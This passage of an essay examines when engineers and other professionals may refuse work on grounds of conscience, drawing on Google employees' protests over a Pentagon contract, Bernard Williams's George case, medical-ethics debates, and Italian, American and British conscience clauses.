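Employees' influence is hard to judge. Before Google signed its Pentagon agreement in April 2026, Turner tried to influence it with a 25-page proposal that included contract language and oversight mechanisms. He says experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior staff gave it an initial review, but the senior staff never got back to him. A few weeks later, he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

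The reported terms would give Google itself little control. According to Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest*, the agreement gives the company no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and requires it to adjust its AI safety settings when the government asks. SAN quotes a clause under which the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but reports that the clause is not binding. More than 600 employees had asked Google to reject all classified work because harmful uses might otherwise happen without their knowledge, and even principled engineers can hardly restrain uses they don't know about.

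Nolan (2026) judges in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's staff appear to have less leverage than in 2018. Stories like Turner's call for a little caution, since he is describing his own defeat, and an employee whose company quietly accepts her proposal has less reason to write about it. But they show that staying does not guarantee that an employee will be heard.

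A better example for Greene is Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist and committed pacifist who had avoided military projects despite repeated requests. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes how he changed his mind when the military asked him to develop a training simulation for people who worked with nuclear missile launch systems. The simulation would run on the actual command computer, an approach called "embedded training". He worried that operators would have only a small line of text reading "SIMULATION" to show them that the launch button was harmless, and that a programming bug or a moment's confusion could start a war. He took part because he saw that he could help prevent such an accident.

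### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case that makes the influence argument as strong as possible, but he thought the argument was still wrong. The case appears in Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*, in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Williams attacks it. Utilitarianism is roughly the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's welfare.

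George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor and he cannot find work, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to a keener rival who would probably advance the research faster. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

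| | George takes the job | George refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | Continues, probably more slowly | Continues, probably faster |
| George's family | Decent income, less strain | The strain continues |
| George | Works on weapons he opposes | Does not |

George is turning down a job rather than a task, but similar reasoning would apply to a chemist whose current laboratory assigned her the same research. A utilitarian compares the consequences in the first two rows and concludes that George should accept the job. The third row matters only to the extent that it affects someone's welfare, for example by making George unhappy.

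Williams thinks a consistent utilitarian should give George's unhappiness little or no weight in deciding whether he should take the job. If taking it is otherwise right, then feeling guilty about it is irrational by the utilitarian's own standards. Williams also dismisses the idea that George would set a bad example, since George is too obscure for many people to follow.

Williams's main objection is that the utilitarian calculation leaves out the idea that a person is "specially responsible for what he does", in a way he is not for what others do. Opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments around which George has built his life, but the utilitarian treats it as one preference among everybody's, to be dropped when the others outweigh it. The case for George's helping to develop the weapons would also be weaker if his rival were lazier, so on this view what George should do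 with his life depends partly on a stranger's enthusiasm. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's actions and his deepest convictions.

One could accuse George of keeping his hands clean while his children suffer and the weapons arrive sooner. Williams admits that being called squeamish can be unsettling, but he does not think the charge resolves the question. Someone who makes it is treating George's revulsion as an unpleasant experience and asking whether avoiding it justifies the consequences. George takes his revulsion as a sign that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish does not show that he is mistaken.

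The older chemist's plan also has a practical problem, because it depends on George pushing the research less hard than his rival would. If George works slowly on purpose without telling the laboratory, he is disguising a refusal as poor performance. If he works as well as he can, as an honest employee would, the research may go almost as fast as it would have with his rival in the job.

Williams does not think that integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his companion case, a traveler called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen of them if Jim will kill one himself. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, though he denies that this is obvious or can be settled just by counting lives. It may matter, for example, whether the people at risk are present and real, like the captives, or hypothetical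 and in the future, like those George's weapons might kill.

On this approach, an engineer should consider how certain and how serious a harm she could prevent by doing the work. Jim can save nineteen people in front of him. Borenstein knew only that an accident was possible, but he could describe how it would happen and help design safeguards against it. George has only an older man's opinion that someone else would work harder at the job if he refused it.

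## The view that refusal should be allowed under conditions

A compromise between these views is that an employee may decline a task and keep her job if she limits the harm her refusal does to other people. Doctors and medical ethicists have argued for decades about what the limits on refusal should be, mostly over abortion, contraception and assisted dying.

### Brock's three conditions

Dan Brock, who directed the medical ethics division at Harvard Medical School, defended what he called the "conventional compromise" in *Conscientious refusal by physicians and pharmacists* (2008). The compromise covers services that the law and the profession accept but that an individual doctor or pharmacist considers deeply immoral, for religious or secular reasons.

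On this view, a pharmacist who believes it is wrong to supply emergency contraception may refuse to do so, but he must tell a customer who needs it that the option exists and refer her to a colleague who will supply it. The referral must not put an unreasonable burden on her. He may also tell her that he thinks using it is immoral, and why.

The burden condition can rule out a refusal. A Harvard Medical School article about Brock's paper quotes a doctor who says emergency contraception works only within 72 hours of intercourse. If a customer asks for it after 50 hours and a willing colleague is at the next counter, she loses a few minutes. But if the only other pharmacy in the area opens 24 hours later, she will get the drug after 74 hours, which is too late. Brock thinks professionals who refuse without meeting all three conditions should face discipline and civil action, so the pharmacist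 in the second case would have to supply the drug or accept the penalty.

Brock thinks that society has good reasons to respect people's moral integrity whatever their beliefs, but that other values sometimes matter more. He would not, for example, excuse a white doctor who refused to treat black patients out of a belief that the races should not mix.

Most American doctors seem to agree with Brock. In a 2007 survey by Farr Curlin, a physician then at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues, 86% of doctors thought they had to present all the options, and 71% thought an objector had to refer the patient to someone willing. Another 18% rejected the duty to refer, and 11% were undecided. The American Medical Association's *Physician exercise of conscience* (2022) gives similar guidance. It also tells doctors to be mindful of the burden on their colleagues, and says they should refer patients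 "in general", which leaves room for exceptions.

### Why conscience deserves protection

Brock largely assumes that moral integrity is valuable. Wicclair explains why in *Conscientious Objection in Healthcare and Moral Integrity* (2017). Like Williams, he links integrity to acting on one's deepest convictions. Acting against these can bring guilt, shame and a loss of self-respect. People can sacrifice less important beliefs without losing their integrity.

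He illustrates the difference with two doctors in intensive care. One must treat an 89-year-old with advanced Alzheimer's disease, pneumonia and kidney failure, whose family insists on life support. This doctor thinks that is an unjust use of scarce resources, but he routinely tolerates injustices of this kind, so he cannot claim that his integrity is at stake. The hospital might still let him hand over the patient, for example because it would be good for morale. The other doctor believes that sedating a dying patient into unconsciousness is morally equivalent to unjustified killing. She would refuse to offer it even at the risk of losing her job, so she can claim that her integrity is at stake.

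The patient's health and the effects on colleagues and the hospital can outweigh even her claim. In *Pharmacies, pharmacists, and conscientious objection*, Wicclair argues that whoever holds a pharmacy's license has an obligation to dispense the medicines that local people need, and that this obligation can override conscience. Similarly, a company that has promised a customer a reactor test has to deliver it, but it can usually do so with any qualified engineer.

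Wicclair does not count refusals on clinical grounds as conscientious objections. A surgeon who will not remove a brain tumor because the patient has only a 5% chance of surviving the operation is doing what other doctors would expect, and he needs no special permission. An engineer who thinks a test endangers a town is in much the same position. She needs her manager to consider whether her professional judgment is right, not to make an exception for her beliefs.

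### The case against letting doctors refuse

Savulescu (2006), in *Conscientious objection in medicine*, argues that a doctor's conscience has little place in modern medicine. He thinks the law, the fair distribution of limited resources and the patient's informed wishes should determine what care patients get. He writes that people whose values stop them from offering legal, efficient and beneficial care "should not be doctors." But he tolerates objections that leave the quality, efficiency and fairness of the service intact, so his position is closer to Brock's than it first sounds.

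Stahl and Emanuel (2017), in *Physicians, Not Conscripts*, reject the comparison that hospital objectors often make between themselves and wartime objectors, because the state forced conscripts to serve, whereas doctors choose their profession. An American conscript seeking exemption also had to object to all wars, let officials assess his sincerity, and then do alternative service or go to prison. A doctor can object to a single procedure without convincing anybody or facing a penalty. Stahl and Emanuel conclude that doctors who cannot accept their profession's standards should choose a field such as radiology, where the conflict will not arise, or leave medicine.

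Stahl and Emanuel think the profession should decide through debate which treatments are standard. They would let doctors decline to take part in interventions that the profession still disputes, such as physician-assisted suicide, but would require them to inform patients and refer them. They do not include abortion because they consider it medically standard, though politically controversial. They admit that the profession makes mistakes and once sanctioned eugenics. It eventually corrected itself, but under their rule a doctor who refused to perform a eugenic operation before then would have had no defense.

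Schuklenk and Smalling, in *Why medical professionals have no moral claim to conscientious objection accommodation* (2017), add that society gives doctors a monopoly on certain services, so patients have nowhere else to go if all the local doctors decline. A Canadian Medical Association official told legislators that access to assisted dying would not be a problem, since 30% of doctors were willing to provide it. But if those doctors were spread at random, a town with four doctors would have a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of having no willing doctor. Schuklenk and Smalling also object that the willing doctors would have to do more than their share of this work.

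The argument from choice applies equally to engineers, since they also enter their profession voluntarily. The monopoly argument is much weaker, because a company that wants a reactor test can usually ask another engineer or firm. But it regains its force when only one person can do a job, or when the law requires a licensed engineer's signature and few licensed engineers are available.

Schuklenk and Smalling think doctors should expect their profession's work to change, just as academics have to accept that their universities may tell them to teach online. They would still try to accommodate doctors who had practiced for a long time before a significant change, but they deny that these doctors have a right to accommodation. A scientist who joined Google DeepMind while Google still ruled out weapons work could ask for the same consideration.

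### Replies to the opponents

In *Do not harm*, Snyder Belousek (2026) tries to refute, with a single counterexample, the claim that conscientious objection is incompatible with a doctor's professional obligations. He imagines a healthy patient who asks to have his appendix removed so that he can keep it in a jar. One physician refuses because the operation would not serve the patient's health, which is the purpose of medicine. Another refuses because he believes it is wrong to harm people. Both judge the request by the same criteria and refuse it, so if the first physician has fulfilled her obligations, the second has too, even though his reason is a personal moral belief.

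This seems right, but it does not settle much, because the opponents worry about doctors who refuse treatments that their profession recommends, and no medical body recommends removing a healthy appendix as a souvenir. Snyder Belousek accepts that his conclusion is modest. He does not defend refusals based on discrimination, and he leaves open whether objectors must inform and refer their patients. But he does show that a refusal is not unprofessional merely because the doctor's reason comes from outside medicine.

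Wicclair argues in *Conscientious Objection in Medicine* that opponents of conscientious refusal have not justified a definition of professional obligations that would support their view. *Conscience and the Way of Medicine* (Curlin and Tollefsen, 2019) argues that the two sides disagree about what medicine is for. If doctors are there to provide services, refusing a lawful one looks like a failure to do the job, but if they are there to restore health, they can reasonably ask whether a service does that.

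Giubilini prefers to ask how much a profession may demand of its members. Professionals, especially in health care, usually accept burdens that other people do not, and acting against one's conscience could count as another. This approach probably strengthens the case for engineers who object, since a programmer with no license and no monopoly has promised the public less than a surgeon.

Employees who are free to refuse a task may still do better to accept it. In *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care*, Wilkinson (2017) suggests that doctors should set aside their personal moral beliefs when a treatment is legal, professionally accepted and already provided by their peers. An engineer could follow the same rule for work she merely dislikes, and her manager would probably take her more seriously when she did refuse a task.

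### Is a referral already taking part?

Curlin thinks that a doctor who refers a patient for an abortion becomes "complicit in a gravely immoral action." Even Savulescu and Schuklenk (2017), who are among the strongest opponents of conscientious objection, agree that referral is no solution for the objector. They point out in *Doctors Have no Right to Refuse Medical Assistance in Dying, Abortion or Contraception* that someone who believes abortion is murder can hardly be satisfied with sending the woman to a colleague who will commit it. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Transfer of Care vs. Referral* takes a still stricter view, that a doctor makes a referral if she hands over a list of nearby providers because she believes they will do the procedure.

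Christopher Cowley, a philosopher who defends conscientious objection, thinks objectors can refer patients with a clear conscience. Savulescu and Schuklenk quote his argument that the doctor only describes a widely available fact about what her colleague is willing to do, and is not responsible for what the colleague then freely does. *Protection of conscience* adds that a referring doctor takes no part in the later discussions and shares neither the fee nor the liability. But complicity does not depend on payment, since someone who tells a burglar which house is empty shares the blame even if he takes none of the money.

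Brock's answer is more convincing. He accepts that referring a patient may involve some complicity but, like Sulmasy, treats it as a matter of degree. For example, he holds Donald Rumsfeld, who planned the Iraq war, more responsible for the deaths of Iraqi civilians than the senators who voted to authorize it, and the senators more responsible than the citizens whose taxes paid for it. He thinks a doctor's professional duty outweighs her wish to avoid even a small degree of complicity. Curlin could reply that any share in a murder is a serious wrong.

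In his 2024 book, Wicclair proposes a duty to inform and refer that depends on context. This makes sense, because a patient in a city can find a clinic on her phone, while a doctor in a remote area may be the only person who knows where to send a patient.

The problem is easier to solve in engineering, because a manager knows who else works for him, while a patient may not know who else can treat her. An engineer can return the assignment to her manager without directing him to a willing substitute, which is the step the Catholic center objects to. Briefing the substitute is harder. She could distinguish between telling the substitute what he needs to know to work safely, which protects him, and coaching him to get a better result, which helps the project.

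### Should objectors have to convince a panel?

LaFollette writes that an American who objected to the draft had to show that he had acted in line with his professed belief and was willing to do alternative service. Few men applied, and fewer succeeded. Among medical ethicists, Robert Card has defended tribunals for doctors who object, while Cowley has argued that such tribunals are not the right solution in Britain.

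The case for a panel is that objectors may be insincere. Schuklenk and Smalling say that nobody can verify whether objectors hold the views they profess, and that some claims may be "a convenient way out" of inconvenient work. *Quotas*, a paper on abortion access, also mentions the suspicion that some objectors want to avoid stigma. *Evaluating Nurse Conscientious Objection* (2025) proposes a gentler process than a tribunal, in which nurses explain the beliefs behind their objection and go through a period of guided reflection. Their employer supports the objection if it is reasonable and they still hold it afterwards.

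Wicclair thinks that anyone who wants objectors to give reasons will have difficulty specifying clear and justifiable criteria for judging those reasons. A panel that judges only sincerity will favor people who speak well, while one that judges whether the objection is reasonable has to take sides on moral questions. Schuklenk and Smalling quote the US Supreme Court's view that courts must not rule on the plausibility of a religious claim, and a hospital committee or an engineering manager is hardly better qualified to do so. Wicclair also warns that protecting only those objectors whose moral beliefs are correct would end conscientious objection in health care.

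Alternative service may be a better check than an interview. Clarke (2016), in *Conscientious objection in healthcare, referral and the military analogy*, notes that tribunals in the United States and elsewhere recommended particular forms of it for military objectors. An engineer who can get out of 40 hours of tedious testing by announcing a conviction, and spend the time on interesting design work, has a reason to invent one. She has much less reason if she must do 40 hours of equally tedious inspections instead. Alternative service would not catch someone who wants to avoid a project because she expects it to fail and embarrass her, but it costs less than a tribunal and doesn't require interrogating objectors about their beliefs.

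### The conditions for an engineer

The medical rules on refusal need some changes to suit engineers, because an engineer's refusal usually burdens an employer rather than a patient.

| Condition | For a doctor | For an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice | Tell patients in advance which services she will not provide | Tell the manager as soon as she knows what the work involves |
| A stated reason | Say that the objection is one of conscience | Say whether it concerns danger, the law or a moral conviction |
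| Other work | Keep treating the patient's other problems | Take on work that is about as unwelcome |
| Handover | Refer the patient to a willing colleague | Return the records, pass on known hazards and damage nothing |
| Emergencies | Treat the patient anyway | Help to make things safe before stepping back |

Employees may have to give notice of their objections more than once. *How Are Healthcare Providers Conscientiously Objecting to Abortion in Australia?* (2026) recommends that institutions ask objectors to renew their notice from time to time, because their views may change. A company's projects also change, so an engineer who had no objections when she joined may have some five years later.

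A stated reason is useful even if nobody tests its sincerity, because the manager can learn from it whether he can fix the problem or has to find someone else to do the task.

The rule about emergencies separates refusing a task from abandoning people. *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide* (2025), a systematic review, reports warnings that people could use confusion between the two to justify negligence. Stahl and Emanuel think doctors must provide necessary care in an emergency, whatever their objections. An engineer's duty can be narrower, since she can often remove the danger without finishing the job.

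The chemical engineer's reactor test is safe and lawful, but the product will go into a weapon. She learns on Monday who the customer is, and that afternoon she tells her manager that she will not run Thursday's test because she thinks it is wrong to help make the weapon. She offers to spend Friday cleaning the filters, a job that takes as long as the test and that everyone tries to avoid. On Tuesday she gives her substitute the records of earlier runs and warns him that one temperature sensor reads five degrees low. Keeping quiet about the sensor would be sabotage and might injure him.

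During Thursday's run the cooling pump fails, and she is the only other person in the building who knows how to stop the reaction. She should help, which is consistent with her objection because stopping the reaction protects people and makes no product. If she had said nothing until Thursday and walked out mid-run, she would have caused the emergency herself.

The right course is less clear if nobody else can run the test and training someone would take two weeks. If the customer can wait, the company should probably accept the delay. If not, the manager has to choose between insisting and losing the order. Brock would put the patient first in a similar medical case, but a lost order is rarely as bad as a patient going without treatment. A small firm that would have to lay people off has a stronger case for insisting than a large one that would miss a quarterly target.

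These conditions are not enough when the engineer fears for the town, because a smooth handover does not reduce the danger. Before her manager asks a colleague to run the test, he should get an impartial opinion on the risk, as NSPE's ethics board suggested in the dispute over unsafe machinery.

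## What followed where doctors and scientists gained a legal right to refuse

Conscience clauses are legal provisions that let people decline a specified kind of work on moral or religious grounds. Doctors' exemptions from abortion are well known, but Italy, the United States and Britain also have clauses that cover scientists. Researchers have studied these much less, although a laboratory is more like an engineering firm than a maternity ward is.

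### Three clauses that cover scientists

According to Sansolini (2005), in *Conscientious Objection*, some laboratory technicians in Italy refused in 1992 to work in a new laboratory that would experiment on animals. A national campaign followed, and in October 1993 Italy passed Law 413, which lets doctors, researchers, nurses, technicians and students refuse to take part in such experiments. Sansolini calls it the first law in the world to do so.

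Italy's *Legge 12 ottobre 1993, n. 413* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 1993) lets people who oppose violence against all living beings refuse to take part directly in activities specifically and necessarily aimed at animal experiments. Job applicants declare their objection when they apply, and students tell the teacher when the course begins. Either can withdraw the objection at any time. Nobody may be disadvantaged for refusing, and an employee who objects has a right to other work at the same grade and pay, as far as existing staffing allows. Universities must make laboratory sessions with animals optional and offer a way to pass the exam without them.

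Objecting takes little effort. Staff who use the University of Chieti-Pescara's template, *Fac Simile di Dichiarazione di Obiezione di Coscienza alla Sperimentazione Animale* (2024), give their name, birthplace and address and declare that they object to every act connected with animal experiments. The law does not set up a panel to test their sincerity.

The rule on timing has a gap, however. Suppose a technician joins a plant laboratory that later starts experimenting on mice. She had no reason to declare an objection when she applied, and existing staff could declare one only in the first six months after the law came into force. The ban on unfavorable consequences might still protect her, because it covers anyone who refuses, but the law gives her no later opportunity to declare. The technicians whose refusal led to the law seem to have been in a similar position.

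The American clauses are the Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church. According to the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Federal Conscience Laws Fact Sheet*, Congress wrote the first in 1973 to cover abortion and sterilization, and extended them in the National Research Act of 1974 and again in 1979. The 1974 extension went well beyond abortion. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Sterilization or abortion*, no individual has to help with "any part of a health service program or research activity" funded by the federal health department if doing so would be contrary to his religious beliefs or moral convictions. Organizations that receive the department's grants or contracts for biomedical or behavioral research also may not discriminate against health care personnel for taking part, or refusing to take part, in lawful research.

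Congress did not require people who refuse to make a declaration, give notice or hand over their work, and the law's text sets out no remedy for someone whose employer ignores the right. The right also depends on who funds the work. A statistician who objects to the use of fetal tissue would have a right to refuse to work on a study that uses it if the department funded the study, but not if a drug company did.

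Britain's clause, the shortest, is section 38 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. It covers everything the Act governs, including fertility treatment and research on human embryos. A person with a conscientious objection to one of these activities is not under "any duty, however arising" to participate. This seems to include contractual duties, so an embryologist could refuse to experiment on embryos even if her contract requires it. In a legal dispute she has to prove that she has a conscientious objection, though in Scotland her oath is enough. The section does not mention retaliation or a right to other work.

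| Clause | Who may refuse | What they may refuse | Procedure | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Law 413 | Doctors, researchers, technical and nursing staff, students | Taking a direct part in animal experiments | Declare when applying for the job or starting the course | No detriment, and other work at the same pay if staffing allows |
| US, Church Amendments | Any individual, though the ban on discrimination covers only health care personnel | Abortion, sterilization, and any part of research that the health department funds | None | No compulsion, and no discrimination by funded organizations |
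| UK, section 38 | Any person | Any activity under the Act | None, but the objector must prove her objection in court | No duty to take part |

### Who knows about the Italian law

Italy's Law 413 requires every institution that experiments on animals to tell its workers and students about their right to object and to give them a form. In 2009 the National Bioethics Committee, which advises the government, sent a questionnaire to 128 university science faculties. Of these, 87 replied that they had told their students, and 28 of the other 41 said their courses did not involve animal experiments. The Hans Ruesch Foundation, an association that campaigns on the issue, then checked the websites of the 87 and found the text of the law on only 10.

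In *Conscientious Objection to Animal Experimentation in Italian Universities* (2017), Baldelli, Massaro and colleagues describe these earlier checks and add their own. In 2016 they searched the websites of the same 128 faculties for the law and the declaration form, first by browsing the likely sections and then by using the search box. They judged 37 websites adequate, found the information hard to reach on 18, and found nothing on 69. The other four websites did not work.

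This method shows what a student could find online, but a lecturer may have explained the law in class. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge this and mention two other possible reasons for the poor results. A university reform had moved many faculties into new departments with new websites. A 2014 law had also banned most use of animals in teaching, except in veterinary degrees and some postgraduate courses, so many faculties may have thought they had nothing to announce. Laboratory staff have the same right to this information, but the study covered only what universities told students.

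The Foundation sent reminders to the 77 faculties that had claimed to inform students but had not posted the law, and 14 complied. Another campaign group, ARA, sent reminders to 81 faculties with nothing about the law on their websites, and 39 complied.

*Conscientious Objection to Animal Testing* (Baldelli, Biolatti and colleagues, 2019) reports on a questionnaire answered by 384 students of human medicine and 349 students of veterinary medicine. Among the veterinary students, 72.2% knew that the law existed, compared with 59.6% of the medical students, so about a third of all respondents did not. Very few had ever used it, though 81.7% of the veterinary students and 59.1% of the medical students were interested in a course on alternatives to animal experiments.

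A questionnaire of this kind cannot easily distinguish between the possible explanations for the low use. Perhaps few students objected strongly enough. The 2014 ban had also left medical students with little to refuse. Or students may not have wanted to annoy the people who would mark their exams. This is plausible because Sansolini recalls that LAV, an Italian animal rights group, had to help students who had problems with their teachers in the law's early years.

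There is even less evidence about working scientists. The University of Florence has an objection form for professors, researchers and staff, who may send a copy to the campaign group LAV for its national statistics. Figures collected this way would probably undercount objectors and wouldn't show how employers treated them.

### Access to abortion in Italy

Italy keeps much better records of doctors who refuse to perform abortions, because each objector must make a formal declaration to the local health authority and to the director of the hospital. *The impact of gynecologists’ conscientious objection on abortion access* (Autorino, Mattioli and Mencarini, 2020) reports that the share of gynecologists who object rose from below 60% in 2002 to 71% in 2016. The share has since fallen to 60.5% in 2022 and 57.1% in 2023, according to AOGOI (2026), an association of Italian hospital gynecologists.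 AOGOI also reports that in 2022, 25% of gynecologists objected in Valle d'Aosta and 90.9% in Molise.

Many of these doctors object for religious reasons, but probably not all do. Only 27.5% of Italians attended a place of worship weekly in 2016. The European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors a European treaty on social rights, found that doctors who performed abortions had heavier workloads and worse career prospects than objectors.

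When doctors use their legal right to refuse, they leave more work for their colleagues, which can lead more of them to refuse. Suppose ten doctors share 20 abortions a week, or two each. If five object, the others do four each. If nine object, the last one does all 20 and not much else, so she has a strong reason to object too, whatever she believes.

Autorino and colleagues analyzed regional statistics and more than a million records of abortions in Italy from 2002 to 2016. After accounting for differences between regions and between women, they found that where more gynecologists objected to performing abortions, women were more likely to leave their home region for one and waited longer to have it. The effect seemed stronger for women in poorer regions or with other economic disadvantages. Delays matter because Italian law generally allows abortion only in the first 90 days of pregnancy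 and, except in urgent cases, requires a woman to wait seven days after a doctor certifies her request.

This evidence is good but observational. Women also travel because a hospital elsewhere has a better reputation, because they live near a regional border, or because they don't want a neighbor to recognize them. In a region that disapproves of abortion, more doctors may object and more women may want privacy, without one causing the other. To test whether hospital quality explained the travel, Autorino and colleagues also looked at travel for childbirth, since a woman avoiding a bad local hospital would presumably avoid it for a birth too. The patterns for births and abortions were only moderately similar, and in half the regions they ran in opposite directions, so hospital quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

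The records also leave out women who gave up on having an abortion, left Italy to have one or had a clandestine one, so the study may understate the harm.

The Italian health ministry's *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione della legge* (2026), a report to parliament on 2023, concludes that any remaining problems with access to abortion may come from how regions organize the service, and not from the number of objectors. It puts the average workload at 0.8 abortions a week for each gynecologist who does not object. The number of these gynecologists rose from 1,408 in 2014 to 1,900 in 2023, while abortions fell by 31.9%. In 2023, 92.5% of abortions took place in the woman's home region, and 80.4% within 14 days of the certificate, up from 59.6% in 2011. *Sempre più pillole, sempre meno obiettori* (2026), in the Italian bishops' newspaper Avvenire, calls complaints about access entirely unfounded.

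But the ministry's average is a poor measure of access. Suppose a region has two hospitals, and four willing doctors at one perform four abortions a week between them while everyone at the other objects. The average is one a week per willing doctor, yet women near the second hospital have to travel. The ministry's own figures show such gaps in access. Only 327 of the 535 hospitals with obstetrics or gynecology wards perform abortions, and in Campania and Bolzano fewer than 30% do. The ministry also found that 196 gynecologists who do not object, and who work where abortions take place, perform none.

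Domani's *In Lombardia cresce l’uso del metodo farmacologico per l’Ivg* reports that 46% of gynecologists in Lombardy objected to performing abortions in 2025, but that in five hospitals all of them did.

Poor organization and conscientious objection can both help explain why a hospital has no doctor willing to perform abortions. Italian law requires regions to guarantee access, if necessary by bringing in staff from elsewhere, so a region that leaves a hospital without one has organized its service badly. But the region would not need to bring anyone in if fewer of its doctors had refused.

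The shorter waits may have another cause, as the ministry attributes them mainly to abortion pills, which accounted for 59.4% of abortions in 2023. Critics still think the official picture is too favorable. In Domani's *Legge 194, i dati con un anno di ritardo*, the opposition deputy Gilda Sportiello complains that the data are three years old and not broken down locally. The complaint about local data is a bit unfair, because an appendix gives the workload at each site. In September 2026, the trade union CGIL still listed objection among the obstacles to abortion, along with shortages of staff and facilities, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Aborto. Cgil* (2026).

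### Referral rules

Italy is generous to doctors who object to abortion, even compared with other countries that allow objection. Its law does not require them to refer a woman to a willing colleague, and it lets them decline to issue the certificate she needs. England, Norway and Portugal also let doctors object but require a referral. Bulgaria, Finland and Sweden don't allow objection.

Brock included a referral duty in his conditions because it ought to save patients time. It should matter most in a country like Portugal, where by one estimate 80% of gynecologists refuse to perform abortions. But no one has measured well how much time it saves, because countries outside Italy lack official figures on objectors, as Autorino and colleagues point out. Regions within Italy are easier to compare because they share the same law. In 2016 nearly all hospitals with the relevant wards in Tuscany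 and Liguria offered abortions, compared with a quarter of those in Campania, so a region can evidently have both a conscience clause and a working service.

In the United States, the Church Amendments do not require objectors to refer patients, and some advocates want to keep the right free of conditions. In comments on a proposed federal rule, the Christian Legal Society (2023) and other groups argued against weighing a doctor's conscience against patients' access. Under that approach, they said, a Catholic doctor in New York could refuse to perform an abortion because others were ready to do it, but a Catholic doctor in rural Kansas could not. They think a right of conscience should not depend on who else works nearby. Weighing conscience against access is unfair to the doctor in Kansas, as they say, but an unconditional right is unfair to a patient there who has no other doctor to go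 to.

American patients therefore depend partly on what their doctors consider their duty. Most of the doctors in Curlin's 2007 survey accepted a duty to refer, but the survey covered only doctors' beliefs, so it could not show how many objectors withheld a referral or how many patients then went without treatment.

### How far the comparison with engineering holds

The strongest evidence about refusal comes from abortion, where a particular patient has a legal claim to a treatment and a deadline for getting it. A company whose reactor test is late usually loses only money, so most employers can be more tolerant of refusal than hospitals can. There are exceptions, such as an engineer who refuses to repair a hospital's oxygen supply. Animal experiments are closer to most engineering cases because no identifiable patient is waiting for the result. This may be why Italian legislators could promise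 objectors other work at the same pay without requiring objectors to find a substitute.

The medical monopoly that Schuklenk and Smalling describe is especially strict in Italy, where only obstetrician-gynecologists may perform abortions, and only in authorized facilities. Most companies can find another engineer more easily than an Italian hospital can find another doctor to perform abortions.

But the Lombardy figures should worry managers too. If each gynecologist had an independent 46% chance of objecting, the chance that everyone in a department of ten would object is 0.46¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,400. Five hospitals where everyone objects are very unlikely to be a coincidence, unless their departments are tiny. Colleagues influence each other, share a boss and a workload, and may choose a workplace because of its views. The same could happen in an engineering team. A manager who knows that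 10% of engineers dislike weapons work can't assume that one person on a team of ten will refuse, because it's possible that nobody will or that they all will.

Abortion is also a known category of work, which helps doctors and hospitals. A gynecologist can decide whether she objects before she takes a job, and the hospital can plan around her. An engineer may be assigned to a project that did not exist when she was hired, as with the mouse experiments in the plant laboratory. The Church Amendments deal with this by covering any part of any research project that the health department funds, but a manager who gets no notice of an objection will find it hard to plan. A company could instead borrow Italy's transitional rule and give its staff a fixed period to object whenever it enters a new line of work, such as its first defense contract.

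The Italian record suggests that whether a legal right to refuse leaves employers with nobody to do a task depends heavily on the task. In Turin's four hospitals, 61 of 129 gynecologists objected to abortion in 2025 and none objected to assisted reproduction, according to Lo Spiffero's *Aborto, anche a Torino e in Piemonte non obiettori sono la maggioranza*, though Italian law lets them object to both. The comparison is imperfect because some of the 129 may never be asked to provide fertility treatment, but it shows that doctors don't refuse work just because the law lets them. Employers would probably see the most refusals where the work is widely controversial, or where the people who agree to do it end up having to do it repeatedly.

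The comparison is weakest for engineers who fear an accident, because all three scientists' clauses protect moral objections, not predictions of danger. Suppose a virologist at a laboratory with federal health funding thinks an experiment to make a virus more contagious could start an epidemic if it escaped. She might be able to use the Church Amendments by saying she thinks it immoral to expose the public to that risk. But as with the reactor near the town, handing the work to a colleague would not reduce the danger.

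The medical studies also measure only the burdens that refusals create. Autorino and colleagues could count the women who traveled, but no statistics could show whether the objectors had prevented a wrong, because people disagree about whether abortion is one. People do agree that an epidemic or a toxic cloud is bad. If the virologist is right and her refusal makes the laboratory cancel the experiment, she may have saved many lives, but a study designed like the Italian ones would record only the delay.

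## What the law protects when the work is dangerous or unlawful

Conscience clauses do little for an engineer who objects to a broken fan, a missing permit or a risk to the nearby town. Other laws cover these objections, and her protection under them depends on what she knew about the problem, how long she had to act and whom she told first. The leading cases mostly involve maintenance workers and chefs, so an engineer's protection has to be inferred from them.

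### The wire screen at Whirlpool

The main American workplace safety law is the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Section 11(c) forbids employers to punish employees for using any right the Act gives them, such as the right to ask for an inspection. The Act does not mention a right to refuse work, but the Secretary of Labor issued a regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, that recognizes one in rare circumstances. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980).

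At Whirlpool's household appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, conveyors carried parts overhead, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught the ones that fell. Maintenance workers clearing the screen could usually stand on its iron frame but sometimes had to step on the mesh. Several fell partly through, and one fell all the way to the floor and survived. The company began fitting heavier wire in 1973. On June 28, 1974, a worker fell to his death in an area that did not have it yet. Whirlpool then banned staff from stepping on the screen or the frame and told them to clear it with hooks from raised platforms.

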